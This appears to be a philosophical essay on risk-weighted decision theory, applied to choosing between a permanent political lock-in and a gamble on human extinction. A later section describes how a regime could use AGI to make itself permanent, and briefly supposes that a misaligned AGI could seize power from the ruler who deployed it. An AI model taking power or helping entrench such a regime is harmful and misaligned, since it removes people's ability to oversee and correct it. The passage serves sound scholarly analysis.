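REU ranks plans but has no rule for what someone should do when she no longer prefers the plan she started with. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling this.

A naive chooser follows whichever plan looks best at the moment, without asking whether she will stick to it. Offered the weak test, she intends to take the lock-in whatever the result, so she sees no harm in running it. If the gamble passes, she changes her mind and gambles. She therefore carries out the plan worth 0.43, although at the start she preferred an available option worth 0.50.

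A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and treats those predictions as fixed. She foresees that she would gamble after a pass, so for her, taking the test amounts to the plan worth 0.43. She refuses the test and takes the lock-in. She would even accept a slightly worse lock-in, if it was worth more than 0.435, to avoid seeing the result. Wakker's proof and the two-planet example both assume that people choose this way.

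A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and then carries it out. She can run the test and take the lock-in even after a pass, which keeps her score at 0.50. If a better test came along, she would plan to act on its results whenever that plan scored higher.

| | Weak test | If the gamble passes | Value of the plan carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No objection | Gambles, against her plan | 0.43 |
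| Sophisticated | Refuses | Does not arise | 0.50 |
| Resolute | No objection | Takes the lock-in, as planned | 0.50 |

Resolute choice restores the principle that waiting never hurts when it is free, because an agent can always plan to ignore new information or a new ability. In the two-planet example, she could wait and resolve never to use the technology, which would bring her back to −2. Campbell-Moore and Salow call this way of vindicating free evidence somewhat trivial. In the weak test it is, since she gains nothing from a result she has decided to disregard.

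The drawback is that she must sometimes act against her current preference. After a pass, the gamble scores 0.52 and the lock-in 0.50, yet she takes the lock-in because the test could have failed. Another government with the same values and attitude to risk, facing the same 28% risk without having run a test, would gamble. The economist Mark Machina accepts this kind of dependence on the past. As Schlee reports, he argued that Wakker's result holds only if a person's choice at each point ignores outcomes that were possible earlier but no longer are. Someone who rejects that assumption need not refuse information, but she has to explain why the lock-in that would have followed a failed test should affect whether humanity gambles after a pass.

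There is also a practical obstacle to sticking to the plan. Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, argues that nobody can strictly choose for her later self. She can form an intention or restrict her later options, but she will still choose by the preferences she has at the time. The objection is stronger for governments than for individuals, because the officials who receive a test result may not be the ones who ordered it. They could change their predecessors' policy, and under REU they would have a reason to. Only a rule that successors couldn't repeal would reliably hold them to the plan, and such a rule would itself be a small lock-in.

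### Do many gambles cancel out risk aversion?

Sequences also matter to an argument that REU makes little practical difference. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who turned down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would take a hundred such bets. EU has trouble explaining this if he would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. REU explains it easily. At k = 2 a single bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25, but three independent bets are enough to make the package worth taking, and a hundred are worth as much as a sure gain of more than $4,000.

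Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that this apparent success counts against REU. Most people face small risks throughout their lives, such as when they choose a restaurant or decide how to get to work. A resolute person who considered all those choices together would accept nearly every favourable small gamble, just as an EU follower would. Refusing such gambles, which REU was meant to justify, would then be a mistake. Defenders could allow people to consider choices one at a time, or to be less than fully resolute. But the same risk function would then permit almost any pattern of behaviour, and would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk.

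Thoma's picture fits a sophisticated chooser less well. Stefánsson compares her successive selves to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would gain if everyone cooperated. Each self hopes the others will accept their bets, then refuses her own. If the chooser knows there are exactly a hundred bets, she refuses them all and forgoes an almost certain gain.

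In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson proves a general version of the long-run argument and then shows how much it leaves out. If two options differ in expected value, then for any continuous risk function, REU will favour the one with the higher expected value when enough other independent gambles accompany the choice. These gambles can differ from the first one, provided that they carry some risk and their riskiness stays within bounds. This result is closely related to the way background uncertainty makes one option stochastically dominate another.

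It can take an enormous number of repetitions for REU to favour a risky option. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101. At k = 2, the REU formula favours the risky option only if the choice is repeated about 320,000 times. Wilkinson says eleven repetitions are enough, but that can't be right, because after eleven tries there is still an almost 90% chance of having cured nobody. The larger number makes his case against the long-run argument much stronger than he claims.

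Wilkinson also points out that for any fixed number of other gambles, there are stakes high enough for REU and expected value to disagree. The choice between a lock-in and an extinction gamble is plausibly one such case. Suppose a hundred independent events will each raise or lower the value of humanity's future by 1% of the value of flourishing, with even odds. At k = 2 and ℓ = 0.5, including these events raises the highest acceptable extinction risk only from 29% to about 31%. Thoma restricts her conclusion to small stakes, and thinks that a theory that matches EU there is no real alternative to it. Wilkinson replies that a moral theory matters most when the stakes are high, so a disagreement confined to such cases would still be important, and he is clearly right about choices that involve human extinction.

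Thoma's argument makes it harder to estimate k from everyday behaviour. Someone who refuses Samuelson's bet when she considers it alone must have a k above about 1.6. If she were resolute, knew that she would get a hundred such bets and still refused them all, her k would have to be above a thousand. The refusals look the same in both cases, so before we apply her everyday caution to humanity's future, we need to know whether she was thinking about one bet or a lifetime of them.

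### A gamble that cannot be repeated

The long-run argument works because gains and losses add up. A donor who fails to cure anyone today can still succeed tomorrow, and over many attempts her good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Extinction ends the series, so no later success can make up for it.

Suppose the route to flourishing consists of ten steps, each with an independent 5% risk of extinction. Humanity has about a 60% chance of surviving them all and flourishing. The series is worth 0.60 under EU but only 0.36 under REU with k = 2, so a lock-in worth 0.5 ranks below it under EU and above it under REU. With twenty steps, the figures drop to 0.36 and 0.13. REU doesn't approach EU as the series gets longer, because its value is always the square of EU's. However many steps there are, the REU chooser would accept a total extinction risk of at most 29% to avoid the lock-in.

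Wilkinson finds that sophisticated choosers also depart most from expected value at the end of a sequence. Someone making her last decision has no later gambles to combine it with, so she must judge it by itself. A permanent lock-in is close to a last decision for humanity, since it removes most of the later choices that could offset a bad result, and extinction removes all of them. Independent gambles of similar size elsewhere in the universe could still push a risk-averse chooser towards EU. This is Tarsney's argument from background value, which doesn't require humanity itself to face repeated gambles.

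## Whose attitude to risk should decide for everyone, including future people?

REU lets each person set her own degree of risk aversion, within limits. This is harmless when a birdwatcher plans her own trip, but a government choosing between a lock-in and a gamble on extinction chooses for everyone. If the lock-in is worth 0.5 and the gamble carries a 35% risk of extinction, someone who follows EU would gamble, while someone at Buchak's limit of reasonable caution, a k of about 2.6, would choose the lock-in. A theory that allows both attitudes needs a rule for choosing between them.

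### Caution as the default

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a rule she calls the Risk Principle. Under this rule, if we know the attitude to risk of the person we are choosing for, we should use it. Otherwise, we should assume that they are as risk-avoidant as a reasonable person can be.

Mogensen recounts one of Buchak's examples, in which an acquaintance has an injury that could be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave him with moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. He might reasonably choose either for himself, but if we don't know his attitude to risk, Buchak thinks we should apply ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

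Her reason is that we should choose in a way nobody could fault. If no reasonable person would reject an option as too risky, we can defend it however things turn out. If some reasonable people would reject it, we need grounds for thinking that the person we are choosing for is not one of them. Choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream for a friend is different, because neither is the safe choice, and the slightest evidence about his tastes is enough to decide.

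Someone could also complain that we were too cautious on his behalf. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why this complaint should count for less than the complaint that we took too much risk, but she appeals to ordinary practice. A carpool driver who finds that her seatbelts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive without them, but not to fix them first and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

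Buchak extends the principle to future people, whose attitudes to risk we don't know. In her climate example, unrestricted emissions carry a 5% chance of drastic warming, worth −10,000 to future people, and otherwise bring them 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of drastic warming to 1% but lowers the value of the good outcome to 0. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected utility, at −25 compared with −100 for the limits. At k = 2.5, however, future people would prefer the limits, which score −248 compared with −764 for unrestricted emissions. She concludes that when a decision mainly affects a large group of future people, we should weight the worse outcomes much more heavily than the better ones.

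Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, challenges caution as the default, arguing that we may sometimes take a riskier option for someone else even when it has a lower expected utility. She finds this easier to justify when every option is bad. Severe lock-in and likely extinction are both bad, so on her view a government choosing between them might be allowed to take more risk than expected utility theory permits.

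### The roped hikers

Pettigrew supports a weaker form of Buchak's principle with a mountaineering case. Eight hikers are roped together below a dangerous stretch, and the leader, who can't consult the others in time, must decide whether to continue. If she falls, the whole group will fall and be seriously injured. All eight place the same values on reaching the summit, turning back and getting hurt, but five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

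He infers that risk-averse people deserve extra weight, but he thinks Buchak gives them too much. Her principle would forbid us to take a risk for an acquaintance if there were a one-in-a-million chance that the acquaintance would refuse it. It would let the most cautious reasonable person veto nuclear power if it were extended to groups. It would also rule out a holiday in Bucharest that might be merely good or might be wonderful, in favour of one in Budapest that is sure to be very good, even though neither would harm anyone.

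Pettigrew therefore restricts his principle to choices that might cause harm. Under it, the chooser combines the attitudes of everyone affected, for example by averaging their risk functions, and gives risk-averse people more weight. If she is unsure of someone's attitude, she combines the attitudes that person might have according to their probabilities, again with extra weight on the cautious ones. If she doesn't know which population her choice will affect, she does this for each possible population and combines the results in the same way.

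Pettigrew puts no numbers on the hikers' choice, but we can give it the same values as the choice between lock-in and extinction: 0 for injury, 1 for the summit and 0.5 for turning back. Suppose that five hikers follow EU and three have a k of about 2.6. If we average their risk functions equally, the highest acceptable risk of injury is 38%. If we give the three cautious hikers double weight, it falls to 33%. At a 40% risk, the group should therefore turn back even under the equal average, although five of the eight would continue. So Pettigrew's verdict about the hikers doesn't always require extra weight for the risk-averse.

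Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think consent explains the case better. The leader should turn back because she would otherwise expose people to serious harm they hadn't agreed to. Consent also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know his attitude to risk, and why we may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew can allow the raffle ticket only by restricting his principle to harms, and then the appeal to harm seems to provide most of the explanation.

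Consent doesn't settle the choice between a lock-in and an extinction gamble, however. Turning back harms none of the hikers, but both of these options would impose serious harm on people who had agreed to neither. A duty to avoid such harm counts against both, so the government still has to decide how to weigh a certain harm against a possible one.

### How risk-averse are people?

Pettigrew's stronger conclusion, that even people who aren't risk-averse should favour hastening extinction, depends on most people being risk-averse, both now and in the future. He cites three works for this, from 1979, 2001 and 2003, the last of which tests Allais's paradox with health outcomes. But the usual choices in Allais's paradox don't show that people are cautious at every probability. Tversky and Kahneman's weights, which exaggerate small chances of a gain, produce the same choices if the middle prize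 is worth 68% to 95% as much as the top one.

We can compare these weights with the other attitudes by using them as a risk function and leaving out the rest of prospect theory. The table shows the highest extinction risk that is acceptable under each attitude.

| Value of the lock-in (ℓ) | EU | Buchak's limit (k ≈ 2.6) | Tversky and Kahneman's median weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 2% | 0.4% |
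| 0.5 | 50% | 24% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 59% | 97% |

On these estimates, the typical person is more cautious than Buchak's limit when the lock-in is mild and bolder than EU when it is severe. That person would form the authoritarian world government to remove a 1% risk of extinction, but would accept a 97% risk of extinction to escape a lock-in worth 0.1. It is therefore too simple to say that most people are risk-averse. Buchak says that most people are much less risk-avoidant than her limit.

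Evidence on how people choose for others gives her default some support. A review by Pavel Atanasov, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), combined 28 effects from 18 studies and found that people were slightly more risk-averse for others than for themselves, by 0.15 standard deviations. The difference was 0.33 where losses were possible and not significant where people could only gain. This fits Pettigrew's restriction to harms, although 0.15 and 0.33 are both small differences.

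However, people do not seem to follow a rule of deference. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) reports a later meta-analysis in which people's choices for others were only weakly related to their predictions of what those others would choose. Such findings describe how people behave, and their caution could reflect a bias as easily as a moral insight.

### When everyone prefers the other option

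Even a government that knew everyone's attitude to risk would have to decide how to combine those attitudes with people's welfare. Mogensen illustrates the problem with two people who both have k = 2. They can each have a welfare of 5, or a coin flip can give one of them 11 and the other 0. Each values the flip at 2.75, so both prefer the safe option. If we work out each person's REU and add the results, the safe option is better, at 10 to 5.5. If we add up welfare first and then apply their shared risk function, the flip is better, because it guarantees a total of 11 instead of 10.

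Pettigrew's principle adds up welfare first, so it can rank one option above another that everybody prefers. In Pettigrew's own example, Ann is risk-neutral and Bob has k = 1.4. A coin flip gives 12 on heads and −8 on tails. Under option A, Ann faces the flip and Bob gets 0. Under option B, Bob faces the flip and Ann gets 1. Ann prefers A because the flip is worth 2 to her, and Bob prefers A because the flip is worth −0.42 to him. But the principle ranks B higher because its total is higher however the coin lands, 13 rather than 12 on heads and −7 rather than −8 on tails.

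Pettigrew replies that if an outcome's value is its total welfare, any plausible theory of choice would pick B, because B is better in every case. EU would overrule Ann and Bob just as REU does. This answers the charge that REU is to blame, but leaves open whether a principle meant to respect people's attitudes should produce such results.

Following each person's preferences has its own cost, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show with two policies that hand out small and large benefits.

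| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | Ann small, Bob large | Ann small, Bob nothing | Ann small, Bob nothing |
| Second policy | Ann large, Bob small | Ann nothing, Bob small | Ann small, Bob nothing |

Here Ann and Bob both have Allais's pattern of preferences. Ann prefers the first policy because it guarantees her the small benefit. Bob prefers it because he would rather have a 1% chance of the large benefit than a 2% chance of the small one. At k = 2, both preferences hold whenever the large benefit is worth between 4 and 200 times as much as the small one.

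But in every column, the two policies give out the same benefits and differ only in who gets which. A government that is impartial between Ann and Bob has no reason to prefer either policy, and it could hardly ask a third person to give something up for the first policy. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that if REU is right about rational preferences, these preferences don't always reflect what is in a person's interest. We then have less reason to follow them, except perhaps when acting as someone's legal proxy or elected representative. They acknowledge that we could avoid this conclusion by requiring impartiality only between people's prospects, not between their final benefits.

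Mogensen uses a similar table against Pettigrew. He argues that we should take people's attitudes to risk into account because we should be able to justify our choices to each of them, and that we can't do so when they all oppose the choice. He doesn't assume that overruling a unanimous preference is always wrong.

In *Utilitarianism and risk* (M-Phi, 2023), Pettigrew argues that we need to justify only the attitude to risk we use, not the choice it leads to. Utilitarianism doesn't settle which attitude to use, just as it doesn't settle which probabilities to use when reasonable people disagree about the stock market. We can fill that gap with an attitude we can justify to everyone affected. If they then protest that they all preferred another option, we can reply that each considered only her own welfare, while we considered the total.

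Mogensen's reply seems decisive for cases like the two policies. Both policies have the same total in every column, so any risk function would permit the second. Telling Ann and Bob that we used their own attitudes to risk doesn't justify that policy to them, because we could have chosen it whatever their attitudes were. To respect their shared preference, the government would have to care about something besides how good the outcomes are. Pettigrew's argument is addressed to people who care only about how good the outcomes are, so they cannot repair it in this way.

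Buchak (2026) argues that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits among several people. In earlier work, she derived a rule for distributing benefits from what risk-averse people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Nebel's *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* argues that this method can also violate unanimous preferences and guarantee worse distributions. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects her assumption that people who don't know who they will be should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

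### People who may never exist

The cases so far have involved the same people in every outcome, but a choice between lock-in and an extinction gamble also affects who will ever live. Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk can't guide such a choice. To calculate a person's REU, we need her welfare in every possible outcome. Someone who will be born only if the gamble succeeds has no level of welfare if humanity goes extinct, so the gamble has no REU for her that we could add to other people's. Pettigrew's method still gives an answer, because every outcome has a total level of welfare, but Mogensen has already argued that respect for people's attitudes to risk doesn't support that method.

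Some philosophers assign a welfare of zero to people who never exist, which would solve the problem. Mogensen finds this not believable, because a person who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero. Another solution is to consult only the attitudes to risk of people who will exist whatever we choose, and to treat the effects on everyone else as an impersonal matter. He thinks this is reasonable, but it makes these attitudes largely irrelevant to the long-run future.

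A more ambitious proposal applies REU twice. We first calculate each person's REU assuming that her population exists, and add up the results within each population. We then apply REU to the uncertainty about which population will exist. Mogensen rejects this proposal using an example from Timothy Luke Williamson, in which three states are equally likely and everyone has k = 2.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
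|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, gamble G | 0 | 0 | Never exists |
| Csaba, gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under G, each state has a different population, so the method uses the totals 4, 10 and 10 and gives an REU of 6.67. H differs only in that Csaba also exists in state 3, with a life worth living. States 2 and 3 now contain the same three people, so the method calculates their individual REUs across both states. These are 2.5, 2.5 and 0.25, a total of 5.25, and the value of the whole gamble drops to 4.56. The method therefore ranks H well below G, although the only change was to add a good life and this harmed nobody.

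Mogensen claims only that no known principle avoids such results, so someone may still find one. On his argument, people alive today differ from possible future people because they exist whether humanity ends up in lock-in, extinction or flourishing. Extinction would cut their lives short, so they have a well-defined REU for both options. A government can consult their attitudes about what each option would do to them, but it needs some other basis for weighing lives that may never begin.

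### Attitudes that the choice itself creates

Our choices can also affect how future people feel about risk. In an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, someone could have a child in her turbulent twenties, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or wait and have a different child in her thirties, who is certain to be merely satisfied. The earlier child would grow up risk-averse and the later one risk-seeking. So whichever child she has, she will have chosen wrongly by that child's attitude to risk, because risk aversion favours waiting and risk seeking favours the gamble of having a child earlier.

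Judging each option by the attitudes to risk it would produce raises another puzzle, because it can favor an option that is worse however things turn out. Suppose a child will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life wherever the family lives. Either life would be slightly better in a quiet suburb than in the city, but the suburb would make the child risk-averse and the city would make the child risk-seeking. A risk-seeking person values the same gamble more highly, so by this standard the parent should choose the city.

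Pettigrew suggests that we can at least reject a risky option if we would reject it on behalf of each population that might exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition will often hold. They add that the same puzzles arise even if every possible population is risk-averse, as long as some are more averse than others.

We can apply these examples about parents to a lock-in that shapes what its subjects accept. Suppose a lock-in worth 0.5 teaches people to prize security, so that they have k = 3, while people in a flourishing future would follow EU. If the extinction risk was between 21% and 50%, the lock-in's subjects would be glad that their ancestors had refused the gamble, but if the ancestors had gambled and won, their descendants would be glad that they had gambled. We therefore couldn't tell from either population's approval which choice was right.

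Judging each option by the attitudes it creates would also reward indoctrination. Suppose the lock-in has an even chance of being worth 0.2 or 0.8. To subjects who follow EU, it is worth 0.50, less than the 0.60 that people in a flourishing future would assign to a gamble with a 40% extinction risk. If the regime makes its subjects risk-seeking, with k = 0.5, the lock-in is worth 0.62 to them and ranks above the gamble, even though the regime has not improved anyone's life. The Risk Principle is open to the same abuse if it requires us to defer to any attitude we know, since a regime that shapes its subjects' attitudes can know them in advance. A government should therefore ignore attitudes that an option would itself produce, and rely on those of people alive today or on some standard of what is reasonable.

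### The remaining rules

The table applies the main proposals to a lock-in worth 0.5. The group is again five people who follow EU and three with a k of about 2.6.

| Rule | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|
| The chooser's own attitude | 50% or 24%, depending on who chooses |
| Average attitude of the group | 38% |
| Average in which the risk-averse count double | 33% |
| Buchak's default when attitudes are unknown | 24% |
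| Risk neutrality | 50% |
| Agreement of everyone in the group | 24%, with no ranking between 24% and 50% |

Letting decision-makers use their own attitude to risk is simple, but it makes humanity's future depend on the temperament of whoever happens to be in charge. Mogensen compares it to paternalism. A leader who overrides other people's attitudes without claiming that hers is better has, if anything, less excuse than a paternalist who thinks she knows best.

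Averaging attitudes treats people more evenly, and Thoma cites a proposal to accept public risks when someone with the population's average attitude would accept them. But a government cannot survey future people. It could instead average all reasonable attitudes, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest, though the result depends on which attitudes count as reasonable. If risk-seeking is as reasonable as risk aversion, the average could match expected utility theory. For example, the average of the risk-averse weighting function p² and its mirror image, 1 − (1 − p)², is p, the weighting used in expected utility theory.

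Risk neutrality avoids several of the earlier problems. If everyone accepts the same probabilities, adding up people's expected welfare gives the same result as taking the expectation of their total welfare. The expectation of total welfare is also defined when different people exist in different outcomes. Health economists often take this approach, maximising expected years of healthy life whatever the patients' own attitudes to risk. But risk neutrality overrides attitudes that REU counts as rational. This matters less if Kowalczyk and Venkatesh are right that such attitudes don't always reflect people's interests.

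The most modest rule ranks one option above another only if every reasonable attitude does. If the reasonable attitudes are the power functions from EU to Buchak's limit, this rule can settle some cases. For a lock-in worth 0.95, people with any of these attitudes would accept an extinction risk of up to 2%, so they would all refuse the world government and live with the 1% risk. But someone with Tversky and Kahneman's weights would form the world government, so there is no agreement if her attitude is reasonable too. Including people who care five times as much about the better half of the outcomes as about the worse half would also widen the range of extinction risks for which the rule gives no ranking. For a lock-in worth 0.5, that range would then run from 24% to at least 70%.

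A government facing a risk within that range still has to act. When it decides on behalf of future people, the stronger case is for risk neutrality, because it still works when the choice determines who will exist, and because under it no regime can improve its score by changing its subjects' attitude to risk. Buchak's default shares the second advantage, but it relies on an asymmetry between complaints that she cannot explain. The case for deferring to people's own attitudes is stronger for people alive today, whose attitudes we can find out, especially when the government is their elected representative.

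## How likely, how lasting and how bad would a lock-in be?

Even after a government decides how cautious to be, it can't rank the two options without knowing how long the lock-in would last, how good or bad it would be, and how likely each outcome is. Researchers have described in some detail how a regime could use advanced AI to make itself permanent. They know much less about how good or bad the result would be, and for some kinds of lock-in, nobody has a good estimate of the probability.

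### How a regime could make itself permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman count a feature of the world as locked in from a certain time if people had good reason to be unsure of its long-run future before then, and much less reason afterwards. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows. The definition covers a dictator who could change course but never will. It also makes lock-in a matter of degree, since it doesn't specify how much the uncertainty has to shrink.

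Regimes have so far been temporary partly because rulers die and cannot fix their successors' values or build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Rebellions, invasions, natural disasters and new technologies have also disrupted rulers' plans. MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can, may remove both kinds of obstacle to a lasting regime.

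Suppose a dominant state wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then either lets the AGI govern or designs every military and police AI to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases. These systems watch for attempts to build AIs with other loyalties. Officials can reload the original AGI and ask it what the constitution requires, which MacAskill compares to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two rival states could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's AIs.

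Rulers could also outlive their natural lifespans. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with digital copies of himself. A regime that could design new minds could choose what its subjects wanted, so it might not need surveillance or terror. Even without a dictator, people might design the next generation to share the morality of the day, or alter their own minds so that no evidence could weaken their religious faith or party loyalty.

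Several powers could share a lock-in if none of them could conquer the others. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a settled star system might hold out against a much stronger attacker. The distances are enormous, aiming across light-years is difficult, and the defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first division of space among these powers could then last indefinitely.

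A regime wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. It could use ten secure years to prepare for twenty more, and those twenty to prepare for another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the regime becomes permanent depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting forever. The technologies above are reasons to expect the risk to fall, but we can't infer from them how fast.

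### Why it might not last

The historical record is the main reason to doubt lock-in. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a strong intuition that the effects of our actions fade, often within years and especially over centuries. New technologies have often shifted the balance of power, and AI would bring unusually rapid technological change, so a regime would have to entrench itself while many things could upset it.

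MacAskill replies that past upheaval does not mean upheaval will continue forever, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but still settles in one slot. Hutchinson also doubts her own intuition, because the world after superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could be unlike any in which people have tried to make lasting changes.

A regime that relied on AGI would also have to solve the alignment problem of making an AI reliably pursue the intended goals. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve it for superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). A dictator who put a misaligned AGI in charge of his army could lose power to it, which would replace one lock-in with another. Even a faithful AGI would meet situations that nobody imagined when its constitution was written, and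 the original version might offer no useful guidance on them.

Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this could be the most important century in history, conceded on his blog Cold Takes that his main treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. MacAskill's account is more detailed and makes a very long-lasting regime credible. But it describes what future technology might allow, so it gives little support to any particular probability that a regime would last a million years.

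Human extinction may not be a permanent loss for someone who values civilisation regardless of who builds it. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If no species did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. That leaves only about a one-in-four chance that the region would stay empty.

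If the replacements were worth 0.4 on average, extinction would be worth 0.3 instead of 0. An EU follower would then accept an extinction risk of up to 71%, rather than 50%, to escape a lock-in worth 0.5. Someone who cares about humanity in particular can still value extinction at 0.

### What a chance of escape is worth

Suppose a permanent lock-in is worth 0.1 and flourishing is worth 1. If the lock-in has a 30% chance of giving way to flourishing, its expected value is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37. The highest extinction risk that an expected-utility maximizer would accept to avoid it then falls from 90% to 63%.

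The chance of recovery makes the lock-in a gamble too, and a risk-averse chooser gives that chance less weight than an EU maximizer does. The lock-in guarantees 0.1 and offers a 30% chance of another 0.9, so at k = 2 its REU is 0.1 + 0.3² × 0.9, or about 0.18. The highest acceptable extinction risk falls only from 68% to 57%. Hope of recovery is therefore a weaker reason for a risk-averse chooser to accept the lock-in than for an EU maximizer.

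An attempt to escape might also go wrong. If half the escapes ended in extinction, perhaps through a war against the regime, the lock-in's expected value would still rise from 0.10 to 0.22. But its REU would fall to 0.09, so a risk-averse chooser would prefer a lock-in with no way out.

| Value if permanent | Chance of escape | Expected value | REU (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
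| 0.1 | 30% to flourishing | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 15% to flourishing, 15% to extinction | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 30% to flourishing | −0.40 | −0.82 |

The last row is for a lock-in as bad as flourishing is good. As before, a gamble between flourishing and this lock-in beats extinction only if the chance of flourishing is above 50% under EU, or 71% at k = 2.

In these figures, recovery has the full value of flourishing, which is reasonable if recovery comes early enough. A tyranny that lasts for the first thousand years of a billion-year future takes up only a millionth of it. Someone who adds up value over time will therefore care much more about whether a tyranny ever ends than about whether it lasts for one century or ten. But the suffering of the people who live under it is a reason to doubt that total value is the only thing that matters.

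The 30% is only an illustration. If the chance of recovery could be anything from zero to 60%, someone who follows maximin expected utility would treat it as zero and value the lock-in at 0.1.

### Are futures either near-best or near-worthless?

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against Dichotomy, the view that the future will almost certainly be either extremely good or worth close to nothing, whatever we do. If Dichotomy were true, most choices between lock-in and extinction would be easy under expected utility theory. We should then accept almost any extinction risk to escape a near-worthless lock-in, and almost no risk to escape a near-best one.

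One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. As people grow richer, they satisfy their selfish wants and have more to spend on moral aims. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible. People can also be wrong about morality, and might, for example, spend the wealth of whole galaxies on temples. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments to keep them from changing his mind.

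Dichotomy could also be true if value had an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would approach. The limit would have to be low enough for most of them to come close, yet high enough that today's world hasn't already done so. Badness also seems to have no matching limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a future in which the solar system is full of beings in excruciating pain, and a technology that would either bring civilisation to a painless end first or make the suffering population ten times as large. If ten times as many victims make the future ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The paper says below 10%, apparently by swapping the two outcomes.)

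If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, ℓ could be far below −1. Civilisation could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If one happy society comes close to the upper limit, a lock-in that used all those systems to cause suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as flourishing is good. Even a tiny chance of such a lock-in would make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

The third argument is that the best use of resources is at least a thousand times as good as almost any other likely use, so a future that misses it is nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence is weak and mixed. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences could be far above ordinary ones. But our sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the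 stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no side on whether the best uses are that much better.

Even if they are, different groups could divide the future's resources. If those who want the best use control a third of the resources, the future is worth at least a third as much as it could be. This is the paper's strongest reply, because it doesn't depend on settling what is valuable. But it applies least well to a lock-in under one ruler, where no other group has a share. An intermediate ℓ would then require a ruler who used a sizable part of the resources well.

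The paper also argues that if we are unsure whether Dichotomy is true, our overall expectations should include intermediate futures. It acknowledges that this argument is incomplete, because if Dichotomy is true, the best futures might be so much better that they dominate the calculation. But the same reasoning would give even more weight to ever more extreme hypotheses, so it is a poor reason to assume that ℓ must be near 0 or 1.

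### Mediocre, oppressive and hellish lock-ins

A mediocre lock-in leaves people reasonably content but wastes most of what the future could offer. Its value depends heavily on whether size matters, which people can disagree about even if they agree on every fact about life in that society. If value levels off at about a hundred billion happy people, ℓ may be 0.9 or more for a peaceful society of that size that never expands, so even an EU follower should accept an extinction risk of at most 10% to escape it. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, the same society is worth almost nothing beside a flourishing civilisation spread over 10²² star systems, and the limit is close to 100%.

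In an oppressive lock-in, people are unfree, poor or afraid, but most of them have lives worth living. Such a lock-in is better than extinction if the good in those lives outweighs the bad. Many people picture a permanent dictatorship this way, with a population that secretly hates the regime. MacAskill thinks contented subjects are more likely, because the regime could design them to approve of it. Their contentment might reduce suffering but would also remove one of the main ways dictatorships fall.

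A lock-in is worse than extinction only if its suffering outweighs everything good in it. Neither loss of freedom nor waste is enough to make it that bad. The most likely causes of such suffering are large-scale cruelty and indifference to enormous numbers of suffering animals or digital minds. MacAskill worries particularly about cruelty, because the people most likely to become dictators are also more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

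### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

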